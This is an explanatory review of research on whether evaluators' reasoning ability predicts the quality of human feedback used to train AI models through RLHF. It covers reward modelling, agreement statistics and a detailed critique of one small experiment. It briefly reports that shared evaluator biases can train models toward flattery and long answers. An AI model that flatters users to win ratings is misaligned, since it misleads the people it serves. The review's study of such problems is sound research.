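# Does evaluator cognitive ability predict the quality of human feedback for AI training?

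## Human feedback, its quality, and the tests given to evaluators

In AI training, human feedback means the ratings, comparisons and corrections people give to a model's outputs, which developers then use to train the model. It is useful where nobody can write the goal down as a rule. For example, there is no formula for a tactful reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. The people who give this feedback, called evaluators, include crowd workers on sites such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, contractors for data companies, and subject experts.

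The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to evaluators' judgements, then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces the idea to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained Atari-playing and robotic agents from people's choices between two options. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to large language models with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

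Evaluators differ in how well they judge model outputs, and those who reason well on tests may also judge outputs well. Checking this requires two measures for each evaluator, feedback quality and test score, and both need to be defined carefully.

### From a comparison to a changed model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. Next they collect comparisons from evaluators and fit the reward model to those comparisons. Finally they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

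In the second step an evaluator sees a prompt with two answers and marks a preference, often on a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Developers usually discard most of that detail and keep only which answer the evaluator chose and which one lost. The reward model is itself a language model, altered to output a single number for each answer. The standard way to connect those numbers to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

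P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. The probability that an evaluator chooses A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the evaluator's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two, so the scores shift much more in the second case.

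In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much.

Nothing in this loop checks the evaluator's choice against the facts. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. The effect of a mistaken choice on the reward model depends on the kind of mistake. If evaluators pick the better of two answers 90% of the time, the formula's best-fitting lead for that answer is ln 9, or about 2.2 points. If they pick it only 75% of the time, the lead shrinks to 1.1. Random mistakes therefore weaken the signal but don't reverse it. If evaluators share a bias and pick the worse answer 60% of the time, the lead becomes −0.4, and training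 pushes the language model towards worse answers. Collecting more data with the same bias will not fix this. Known biases of this kind include preferences for long answers and for flattery.

AI systems now supply many of the judgements that people used to give. Lambert reports that academic work finds AI and human preference data comparable, but that the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage and that people remain essential for establishing ground truth. Human data is also expensive, and a contract of about $500,000 is considered small, so who the evaluators are matters at least to the buyers.

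### Accuracy, consistency and agreement

Accuracy is how often an evaluator's judgement matches the ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct. The ground truth may be the solution to a mathematics problem, a professional fact-checker's verdict or the consensus of a panel of experts. An evaluator who picks the correct answer in 80 pairs out of 100 has an accuracy of 80%. Questions of taste have no ground truth, so researchers have to use measures other than accuracy.

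One of these is consistency, or how often an evaluator gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. It can be low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to their own past questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later with their first choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. Changing to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so not every inconsistent judgement was a reversal. Ten people is a very small sample, but they were judging answers to their own questions, which ought to be close to the most favourable case for consistency.

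Researchers do not always use "inconsistency" in this sense. In the human baseline for *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), one person compared answer A with answer B, and a different person compared them in the reverse order. The resulting measure of inconsistency mixes variation in one person's judgments with differences between people.

Differences between people are the business of the third measure, agreement. The raw percentage misleads, because two evaluators who tossed coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

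κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two evaluators each choose answer A half the time, they would both choose A on 25% of the pairs by chance and both choose B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 80% of the pairs, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

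Correcting for chance agreement can produce odd results. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs but had a kappa of 0. Someone who accepted every pair without reading it would have matched the second annotator just as often. The kappa is not evidence of bad work, because neither figure can separate careful annotators from careless ones when the labels barely vary.

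On realistic feedback data, agreement tends to be moderate. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course and had two of them judge each of 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset made for RLHF. The two made the same choice (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time. Weighted kappa, which treats a clash between A and B as worse than a clash between A and "no preference", was .40. The same people also rated each answer separately, from 1 to 5. The preference implied by a person's own ratings matched that person's direct choice only 60% of the time. Changing the form of the question thus cost about as much agreement as changing the person. (The instructions left "quality" open on purpose, which probably lowered both figures.)

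Agreement depends on what evaluators are asked as well as on the form of the question. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated pairs of responses for similarity. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two evaluators, was .61 for similarity of form but only .33 for similarity of meaning. Nine annotators whose ratings served as the human reference in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reached .996 on another agreement index with a maximum of 1. A low figure may therefore reflect a vague or difficult task rather than weak evaluators, and figures from two projects are hard to compare unless the tasks are alike.

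None of these measures can substitute for accuracy. An evaluator who always picks the longer answer would make the same choices if she saw the same 100 pairs twice, so her consistency would be 100%. She would also agree perfectly with a colleague who had the same habit. But if the longer answer were correct in 55 of the pairs, her accuracy would be 55%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

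An evaluator can be consistent without being accurate, but inconsistency does limit accuracy. When an item has two options and one is right, anyone who switches answers between the first and second showing was wrong once. An evaluator who switches on 30 items out of 100 can therefore average at most 85% accuracy over the two rounds.

Excluding evaluators who disagree with the rest is a reasonable precaution against carelessness, but it can also remove unusually good evaluators, who may spot errors on hard items that everyone else misses. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) left out one of its six annotators because that person agreed with the other five less than they agreed among themselves (.49 against .56). Only a known correct answer can show whether a dissenting evaluator is careless or right, so some projects include a few items that have one. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity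 Through a Multidimensional Lens* these were pairs of identical responses, and in the second round 15 of 16 judgements of such pairs were a 5 on the five-point scale. Items this easy help identify evaluators who are not reading, but they are a poor test of reasoning ability.

### What the tests ask

The shortest of the common tests is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Frederick (2005) introduced it in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* with three questions, each of which invites a quick but wrong answer. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, gave crowd workers a reworded version. In one item, three farmers can plant three trees in three hours, and the worker has to say how long nine farmers would need to plant nine trees. "Nine hours" comes to mind at once because it completes the pattern. The correct answer is three hours,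 because each farmer plants one tree in that time and all nine work at once.

Most people give the tempting wrong answer. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) asked 4,407 people online a parallel question about elves wrapping gifts. Of these, 36% got it right and 59% gave the tempting answer. On the original three items, Frederick found an average score of 1.24 among 3,428 respondents, most of them students. A third scored zero and 17% got all three right. Group averages ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

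Frederick proposed that the test measures the ability or disposition to resist the first response that comes to mind, though researchers dispute how much of the score reflects arithmetic skill. He found some evidence that people think of the wrong answer first. On the best-known item, the hasty answer is 10 cents and the right answer is 5. People who answered 5 had often written 10 in the margin and crossed it out, but nobody had done the reverse. People who answered 10 also thought the question was easier. They estimated that 92% of people would solve it, while those who answered correctly estimated 62%.

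Need for cognition sounds similar, but researchers measure it with a questionnaire. On the scale Frederick used, people rate how far they agree with 18 statements, such as "the notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me", so the score reflects how they describe themselves. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* uses this difference to argue for the CRT, which records what people do when a wrong answer is tempting.

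Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. The classic measure is Raven's matrices, in which the solver sees a three-by-three grid of geometric patterns with one missing and picks the missing pattern from a set of candidates. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) gave participants ten minutes to solve 18 of these. Participants also had to continue number series and work with sets of letters in which one breaks the rule the others follow. The main difference from the CRT is that these puzzles, though hard, do not usually suggest a tempting wrong answer.

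Tests of executive function measure control over attention and working memory. In the Stroop task, a person sees a colour word, such as RED, and must report the colour of the lettering, not the word itself. The score is the extra time needed when the word and the colour conflict, which Burgoyne and colleagues found to average 153 milliseconds. In an N-back task, a person watches a stream of letters or shapes and responds whenever the current one matches the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier, such as two or three, which requires constantly updating a short list in memory. Neither task involves reasoning in the everyday sense.

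Rationality tests collect problems on which people make known errors of reasoning. Burgoyne and colleagues used four types:

- In the Wason selection task there are four cards, showing A, D, 4 and 7, and a rule: a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Which two cards must one turn over to test the rule? Most people pick the A, correctly, and then the 4, which cannot prove the rule false. The right second card is the 7, since an A on its back would break the rule.
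- Conjunction problems describe a person who sounds like a feminist activist and ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can never be more likely, because everyone who fits it also fits the first.
- One type of base-rate problem draws a person at random from a group of 996 women and 4 men, describes the person in stereotypically male terms and asks for the likelier sex. The researchers counted "woman" as correct.
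- Another type gives the rate of a disease and the accuracy of a test. If 1% of people have skin cancer and the test is right 99.5% of the time, a positive result means a 67% chance of cancer. People who ignore the 1% say 99.5%.

Scores on ten Wason problems were low, averaging 0.74 correct. The most ambitious of the larger test batteries is the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, by Keith Stanovich and colleagues, which has 20 subtests. According to a Templeton Foundation article on Stanovich's work, it covers areas including scientific reasoning, probability, financial literacy and beliefs that get in the way of clear thinking. Some of this is knowledge people can learn, so a rationality score partly reflects schooling.

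### How far the scores overlap

Researchers report the link between two sets of scores as a correlation, r. It runs from −1 (high scores on one always go with low scores on the other, along a straight line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Squaring makes most correlations in psychology look small, so it also helps to know how often, in a random pair of people, the one with the higher score on the first measure also has the higher score on the second. For bell-shaped scores, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

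| r | r² | Higher scorer on one measure is also higher on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| .20 | 4% | 56% |
| .30 | 9% | 60% |
| .54 | 29% | 68% |
| .70 | 49% | 75% |

A correlation of .30 between a test and evaluators' accuracy would be real but modest. An employer who used the test to choose between two applicants would pick the more accurate one six times in ten. A correlation of any size does not show that one thing causes the other.

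The tests correlate with each other, but too weakly to be interchangeable. Frederick found a correlation of .43 between the CRT and the Wonderlic, a 12-minute general ability test that employers use. Need for cognition, which measures how much people say they enjoy thinking, predicted CRT scores poorly (r = .22, or about 5% of the variation).

Burgoyne and colleagues studied the link between rationality and intelligence most closely. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 in and around Atlanta, about half of whom had been to college. Single tasks correlated modestly, with Raven's matrices correlating at .39 with conjunction problems and .19 with the Wason task. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* gives the usual range for individual reasoning tasks as about .20 to .35. These correlations are low partly because short tests are noisy, and noise in either score pulls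 a correlation towards zero. The researchers therefore estimated latent factors, which remove much of the noise by keeping only what several tasks have in common. The latent factors for rationality and general intelligence correlated at .54, sharing 29% of their variance. Rationality correlated at .56 with fluid intelligence alone and at .49 with attention control, which they measured partly with the Stroop task. When they forced the correlation between rationality and general intelligence to be 1, as if the two were the same thing, the model fitted the data significantly worse.

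The .54 should be interpreted cautiously. The rationality factor rested mostly on the conjunction problems and had little to do with the Wason task, so it is closer to skill with probabilities than to general rationality. On the disease-test problems, people who did better on everything else gave answers further from the correct one, and the researchers dropped that task from the factor. A broader set of rationality tests may overlap more with intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a correlation of .695 between the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking and a short test of cognitive ability.

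A later twin study suggests that irrational choices may be little more than another sign of lower intelligence (Dolan, 2025, *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*). If so, it hardly matters whether an evaluator study measures rationality or intelligence, provided that the test is long enough to be reliable. On Burgoyne and colleagues' figures, the choice matters a good deal, because general intelligence leaves more than two thirds of the variation in rationality unexplained, so a study that finds no link between feedback quality and one kind of test has not ruled out a link with the other.

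## The Houston experiment: rationality scores and judgements of GPT-4 answers

Only one experiment appears to have given people a rationality test and then measured the quality of their feedback on a language model's answers. Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) ran it from the University of Houston with ten online participants and described it in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They report that participants with high rationality scores judged GPT-4's answers correctly 92% of the time, compared with 66% for those with low scores. When shown the answers a second time, high scorers repeated 92% of their judgements and low scorers repeated 45%.

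The idea came from the team's earlier work. For *Evaluating Irrationality in Large Language Models and Open Research Questions*, Alsagheer, Karanjai and colleagues (2024) gave rationality problems to ChatGPT and to people with master's degrees. The people scored 46% on conjunction problems and ChatGPT scored 28%. Since even educated people did badly, the team advised developers to choose evaluators who "demonstrate rationality in similar tasks". Another version of that study, *Comparing Rationality Between Large Language Models and Humans* (Karanjai, Alsagheer and colleagues, 2024), listed the criteria for choosing evaluators as an open question.

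### What the participants did

All ten participants had at least a bachelor's degree. They first took a 20-item rationality test adapted from Burgoyne and colleagues, and the researchers grouped them by score. Each participant then judged whether 25 GPT-4 answers to new multiple-choice rationality questions were correct.

*From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, a later paper by the same team (Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues, 2025), includes a problem that gives an idea of the material. It describes Jack, who is 35, married and has two children, and asks whether he is more likely to be a professor or a professor who plays the piano. This is a conjunction problem, like the one about the bank teller, so the evaluator should mark GPT-4's answer wrong if it picks the pianist.

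GPT-4 wrote another 25 questions at its default settings, and the participants evaluated those too. This set was meant to test whether their feedback held up on less familiar material, but the authors report no separate results for it. A single psychology PhD student with expertise in rationality assessment produced all the ground-truth labels.

The researchers used two measures. The Test-Retest Consistency Score (TRCS) compares two rounds of judgements on the same outputs:

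TRCS = number of unchanged responses / total number of responses

Bias Deviation (BD) compares an evaluator's judgements with the PhD student's labels:

BD = (1/N) × Σ |Fᵢ − Gᵢ|

Here N is the number of questions, Fᵢ is the evaluator's verdict on answer i, and Gᵢ is the student's label. Fᵢ and Gᵢ are each either 0 or 1, so the difference is 0 when they agree and 1 when they don't. Bias Deviation (BD) is therefore the error rate, and accuracy is 1 − BD. The name is a little misleading, since an evaluator who makes random mistakes gets the same score as one who makes the same number of mistakes all in one direction.

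| Group | Consistency (standard deviation) | Bias Deviation (standard deviation) | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rationality | 0.92 (0.05) | 0.08 (0.04) | 92% |
| Low rationality | 0.45 (0.17) | 0.34 (0.12) | 66% |

The Houston researchers deserve credit for measuring consistency. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues reviewed research on language processing and found that few researchers report how well annotators agree with themselves over time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) makes the same criticism of studies that use human ratings to check AI judges. The Houston researchers don't say how long participants waited between rounds, which matters because people can repeat a recent answer from memory.

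### The case for screening, auditing and weighting

The authors recommend that developers screen evaluators before hiring them, audit the consistency of their feedback, and give more weight to reliable evaluators. They accept that several views can be valid on subjective questions, but argue that structured reasoning problems have a right answer, so disagreeing with the key is an error rather than a difference of perspective. They expect the same to matter in law, medicine and public policy, where correctness is not purely a matter of taste.

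If the numbers are right, the argument is strong. The 20-item test identified the weaker evaluators, but a degree requirement would not have excluded them because they all had degrees. The effect on training could also be large. Suppose the two groups chose between a right and a wrong answer as accurately as they marked single answers. A reward model that best fit the high group's feedback would score the right answer ln(0.92/0.08), or about 2.4 points, above the wrong one. With the low group's feedback, the gap would be ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.7 points.

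Adding people does not always help either. The authors warn that a simple majority vote may "dilute the expert signal". If one evaluator is right 92% of the time, two others are each right 66% of the time, and all three make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right only 85% of the time. A developer would do better to ask the best evaluator alone, or to weight the votes so that this evaluator can outvote the other two.

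Independent evidence suggests that auditing can change the data a good deal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed two datasets of human feedback. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. The researchers also warn that a consistency check can miss a misunderstanding. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable even if the developers meant something else.

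Some of Alsagheer and colleagues' claims go well beyond their data. They criticise companies for outsourcing feedback to cheaper labour markets such as Kenya and the Philippines, which they say produces a narrow range of perspectives, and they propose that decentralised organisations recruit and pay evaluators using blockchain records. Their experiment did not compare countries or payment schemes. They also say that current RLHF pipelines rarely check the quality of human input. That may be true, but it is hard to verify. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF.

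### The screening test resembles the job

The biggest problem is that the screening test and the judging task require much the same skill. Evaluators answered rationality problems in the test, then judged GPT-4's answers to problems of the same kind. Without an answer key, they more or less had to solve a problem to know whether the answer was right. Someone who can solve a conjunction problem on the test will also spot GPT-4's mistake on a similar one. So the result may show only that people who do well on some rationality problems also do well on others.

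This makes the screening test close to a work-sample test, which uses items from the task itself. Such a test can be useful, and a company that needs people to grade logic puzzles should probably give applicants some to solve. But most feedback for AI training concerns other things, such as whether a summary is faithful or a reply is tactful, and the experiment gives no information about those.

The skill carries over only partly from one kind of rationality problem to another, so it would be risky to rely on it carrying over. Burgoyne and colleagues found correlations of .12 to .49 among their four rationality tests. The correlation between the Wason card problems and the stereotype base-rate problems was .19, which means that if one person outscored another on one test, they would also do so on the other only about 56% of the time. The underlying skills are probably more closely related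 than the scores suggest, because the scores are noisy, but an employer has to use the scores.

The team's next paper, *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, seems relevant, though it tested language models rather than human evaluators. Six models answered 1,000 bar-exam questions and 240 rationality items. Within each model, the researchers found no significant correlation between legal and rationality scores, and they concluded that the two abilities are disconnected. The evidence for this is weak because the p-values suggest that each correlation used only seven data points, presumably one for each area of law. Across the six models, which is closer to a comparison between evaluators, the average legal and rationality scores in the paper correlate at about .83. Six models are too few to settle the question, but these figures give little reason to think that reasoning scores are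 useless outside reasoning tests.

### One answer key and an unknown baseline

The overlap between test and task is more of a problem because there was only one labeller. Rationality problems have conventional answers, and some of them are open to dispute. In another example from the team's later paper, a study includes 995 farmers and 5 doctors. One of these people knows a great deal about medical terms, wears a stethoscope and is "an expert in medicine". The team's answer is that this person is more likely to be a farmer.

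The starting odds favour a farmer by 199 to 1, but "doctor" is the better answer if the description is more than 199 times as common among doctors as among farmers, which it could easily be. If the experiment included items like this one, a sensible evaluator could have lost marks for a correct judgement, while evaluators who knew the textbook convention would have done well on both the screening test and the judging task. A second labeller might have caught such items, or at least shown how often experts disagree about them.

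It would also help to know how many of GPT-4's answers were correct, because an evaluator who marked every answer "correct" without reading it would have an accuracy equal to GPT-4's and a consistency of 100%. Two other results give rough estimates of GPT-4's accuracy. It averaged about 61% on the rationality items in the Houston team's later paper. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) reports that GPT-4 reached the correct final answer about 81% of the time on twelve classic reasoning tasks, each given ten times.

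On those estimates, approving every answer would have given an accuracy between 61% and 81%, so the low group's 66% may be no better than it could have scored without reading the answers. The high group's 92% is above both estimates, which suggests that its members could tell good answers from bad. Their consistency score is less impressive, since an evaluator who approved everything would score higher.

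### How much ten people can show

The abstract gives p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 1% of the time. It does not name the statistical test or give the group sizes. Even so, it is possible to work out what the claim would require.

If each group had five people and the researchers used a rank test, which considers only the order of the scores, a two-sided p-value below 0.01 would require every member of one group to score higher than every member of the other. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten places in the ranking belong to the high group, and the groups do not overlap in only two of them. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/252, or 0.008. With any overlap, it would be at least 4/252, or 0.016.

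A split of four and six could also just reach the threshold, since its minimum is 2/210 (0.0095), but the minimum for a split of three and seven is 2/120 (0.017), which is too high.

A t-test, which compares averages, is easier to satisfy. With five people in each group, the reported means and standard deviations give p-values below 0.01 for both consistency and accuracy. The claim is therefore plausible as arithmetic. (In the abstract the authors attach the p-value to the low group's "considerable variability". A standard test of whether the groups differed in spread would give only about 0.04 for consistency, so they probably meant the averages.)

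The researchers give no cut-off score for the high group, and ten people in order of score can be divided in nine places. If the researchers chose the division after looking at the feedback, the probability of getting a result like this by chance would be higher than the small p-value they report. There is no evidence that they did so, but a cut-off fixed in advance would have removed the doubt. The researchers also describe groups "representing varying levels" of reasoning but report only two, so it is unclear whether the results include everyone.

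The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The gap in consistency is 0.47 and the pooled within-group standard deviation is about 0.125, assuming equal group sizes, so the groups are about 3.75 standard deviations apart. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large. For two equal groups, a gap of 3.75 corresponds to a correlation of about .88 between group and consistency.

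A correlation that high is hard to explain given how noisy these tests are. Burgoyne and colleagues estimated the reliability of their rationality tests at .44 to .69, where 1 means no measurement error. The expected ceiling on a test's correlations is the square root of its reliability, so even the most reliable of these tests should not correlate above about .83 with a perfectly measured outcome. Combining three of the tests with equal weight would raise the ceiling to around .87, but 25 judgements also measure a person's consistency imperfectly.

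A correlation from a sample of ten can exceed the ceiling by luck, and the adapted test may have been more reliable than the originals. But the most likely explanation is that the experiment overestimates the true effect, especially since studies with far larger samples find much weaker correlations between reasoning test scores and the accuracy of people's judgements.

### Less consistent than a coin

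The low group's consistency of 45% is the strangest figure, because an evaluator who tossed a coin for every verdict would repeat 50% of them on average.

The low group should have done better than that, because its members were right 66% of the time. An evaluator repeats a two-option verdict either by being right both times or by being wrong both times. If the evaluator has the same accuracy on every item in both rounds, and answers the second round independently of the first, the chance of repeating a verdict is:

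0.66² + 0.34² = 0.44 + 0.12 ≈ 0.55

So one would expect even evaluators who had completely forgotten the first round to repeat about 55% of their answers. Relaxing the assumptions mostly raises this figure, because people repeat more answers if they remember their earlier ones, reason in the same way twice, or find some items easy and others hard.

Consistency could be lower if accuracy changed between rounds. For instance, evaluators who were right 88% of the time in one round and 44% in the other would average 66% and repeat about 45% of their verdicts. A drop that large would be remarkable, and the authors don't mention one. Alternatively, participants may have had more than two response options when the researchers measured consistency, or the two measures may cover different items.

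Luck could also explain the low group's average consistency of 45%. Consistency varied widely within the group, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the group had five members, the standard error of its average is about 0.08, so 45% is only a little more than one standard error below 55%. The low group still looks like an unusually bad sample, which inflates the contrast with the high group. Even the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did better, at 68%, though they were giving preferences with no right answer.

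If we take the numbers at face value and assume that the error rate is an average over both rounds, most of the low group's errors came from people switching their verdicts between rounds. Each switch means one wrong verdict out of two, so the group's switches, on 55% of items, account for 27.5 percentage points of its 34% error rate. Mistakes that people made in both rounds account for the other 6.5 points. In the high group, switches and repeated mistakes account for 4 points each.

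The two groups would then differ little in stubborn errors (6.5% against 4%) but greatly in erratic ones. When the low scorers gave the same verdict twice, they were right about 86% of the time. This supports the proposal to audit consistency, since asking people twice and keeping only the verdicts they repeat would remove most of the bad feedback. It gives less support to the proposal to screen people out, because erratic mistakes do less damage to a reward model than shared biases, and a developer can offset them by collecting more judgements.

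### What the experiment left untested

The researchers measured the stability of people's verdicts, although the paper's subtitle refers to "reinforcement stability". They did not use the feedback to train a reward model or any other model, so its effect on an AI system remains an inference. The participants also judged single answers as right or wrong, while the usual RLHF task is to choose between two answers that may both be flawed.

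In the results, the authors write that "legal experts" gave more consistent feedback than participants from the general population, but they do not mention legal experts when describing the method. Two of the four authors are at law schools and the team's next paper used bar-exam questions, so the phrase may be left over from a related project. If the phrase is accurate, the high group differed from the low group in profession as well as in rationality score, and legal training or experience with close reading could account for some of the gap.

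Some of these omissions may come from the format. The authors presented the work at STAIG@CHI'25, an AI governance workshop at a human-computer interaction conference. The workshop limited papers to four pages, gave each one two reviews and did not publish them in formal proceedings. This suits a pilot study, and the result would be less of a problem if the authors had presented it as one, but they call reasoning ability a "foundational requirement" for evaluators.

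The paper also appeared as a preprint in April 2025, but no fuller version or independent replication seems to have followed. The researchers promised to put the full set of questions on GitHub, which would let others check the answer key and repeat the experiment with more people. They did not promise to release the participants' test scores or verdicts, which others would need to recalculate the results.

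## Spotting wrong chatbot answers and machine-written text

Other researchers have asked people to judge text written by language models, usually with far more participants than the ten in Houston and often with material unlike a reasoning test. Some also measured traits that might predict good judgement, such as fluid intelligence, cognitive reflection, need for cognition or experience of the subject. Where test scores or thinking style predicted accuracy, the correlations were about .10 to .30. The Houston accuracy figures imply a correlation of about .82 if the two groups were equal in size.

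### Catching a planted error

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, recruited 24 professionals from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare. Each read 15 answers by GPT-5 to items adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, a critical-thinking assessment that employers give to job applicants, and said whether each answer was correct. One item presents a short argument that a country without free speech cannot be a democracy. It then asks whether the argument has to assume that free speech hasn't always been an important part of democracy. (It doesn't, because the argument is only about modern societies.)

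Eight of the answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers kept GPT-5's reasoning but changed the final conclusion so that it no longer followed. The table gives the estimated share of correct judgements, with 95% confidence intervals.

| GPT-5's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 71% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |

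On average across the three lengths, the professionals approved about 77% of GPT-5's right answers and 64% of its wrong ones. They were therefore correct about 58% of the time, whereas approving every answer without reading it would have scored 53%. Some participants noticed the errors, and one wrote that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end".

The evidence for the apparent advantage of medium-length answers is weak. The seven wrong answers were spread over three length bands, an average of just over two per band, so one or two easy questions could have produced the 54%.

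A more basic limitation is that the study's statistical model gives each question its own baseline difficulty but has no term for differences between participants. It therefore cannot show whether a few of the 24 people caught most of the errors. Leaving out such a term also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow, because 15 judgements by one person are not independent. The participants also did not take a reasoning test themselves.

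*The Decision to Verify* (2026) separates differences between people from differences between questions. Participants looked for information with the help of a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, a typical participant had an estimated 15% chance of answering a typical question correctly. The chance was about 33% for a participant one standard deviation better than average, and about 53% for a question one standard deviation easier than average. Accuracy therefore varied a good deal between people and even more between questions, although the authors think that one very hard question inflated the figure for questions. A one-unit increase in chatbot literacy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, and a one-unit increase in trust reduced them by about 31%, but neither trait is a measure of reasoning ability.

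### Enjoying thought and checking answers

People with a high need for cognition, who say they enjoy effortful thinking, might check a chatbot's answers more carefully. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this trait with six questionnaire statements in an experiment on hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. Their 560 participants, all in the United States, each rated the accuracy of nine answers to general questions on a five-point scale. Three answers were genuine, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote equal numbers of the answers. About a third of the participants saw only the answers, another third also saw Google results, and the rest ran a search themselves.

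Minor hallucinations were hard to spot. People without search results gave them an average rating of 3.66, compared with 3.98 for genuine answers and 3.01 for major hallucinations. Participants with a higher need for cognition rated major hallucinations lower (p = .016), but they were no better at recognising genuine answers (p = .911) or minor hallucinations (p = .802).

The researchers report an F statistic for this effect and not a slope, but with a single predictor F converts to a partial correlation:

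r = √(F / (F + df)) = √(5.789 / (5.789 + 556)) ≈ .10

That is about 1% of the variation in ratings. Correcting for testing three types of answer also raises the p-value to .048, so this small effect could be due to chance. The same conversion gives a correlation of .14 between need for cognition and confidence. High scorers were more confident about all three types of answer, including the two on which they did no better than anyone else. A developer who gave extra weight to confident evaluators would therefore favour people who enjoy thinking, whether or not they were right.

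Search results lowered the average rating of major hallucinations from 3.01 to about 2.64, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. By comparison, a participant one standard deviation higher in need for cognition rated the same answers only about 0.1 standard deviations lower.

In 2021, before chatbots became common, Buçinca and colleagues found that people often follow an AI's wrong suggestions even when they would have decided better alone (described in Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*). Making people stop and consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced this overreliance, but people disliked the designs that worked best.

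Ghosh and colleagues tried similar prompts on 214 people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts. Asking them to identify the assumptions behind a plan reduced overreliance the most. Their thinking dispositions and familiarity with AI affected how likely they were to revise a judgement, but overreliance depended mainly on which prompt they saw. As with the search results, working conditions seem to have mattered more than the evaluator's personality.

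### Intelligence and reflection scores

At least two recent studies go beyond questionnaires and compare people's reasoning test scores with how they handle a chatbot's answers. Their findings differ somewhat.

The larger study is Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions from an adapted CRT, some alone and others with the option of consulting a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot accurate on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people got about 46% right unaided, 71% when the chatbot was accurate and 31% when it was faulty, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for correct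 answers and given feedback.

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They found more of it among people with lower fluid intelligence, lower need for cognition and higher trust in AI.

This supports the idea that ability matters, but the ability test again overlaps with the task. People with high fluid intelligence can solve more CRT questions by themselves, so they have less reason to ask the chatbot and will more often notice when it is wrong. They might defer as readily as anyone else on a question about contract law. Resisting bad advice is also only part of an evaluator's job. Someone who ignored the chatbot altogether would avoid its wrong answers but also lose the benefit of its correct ones.

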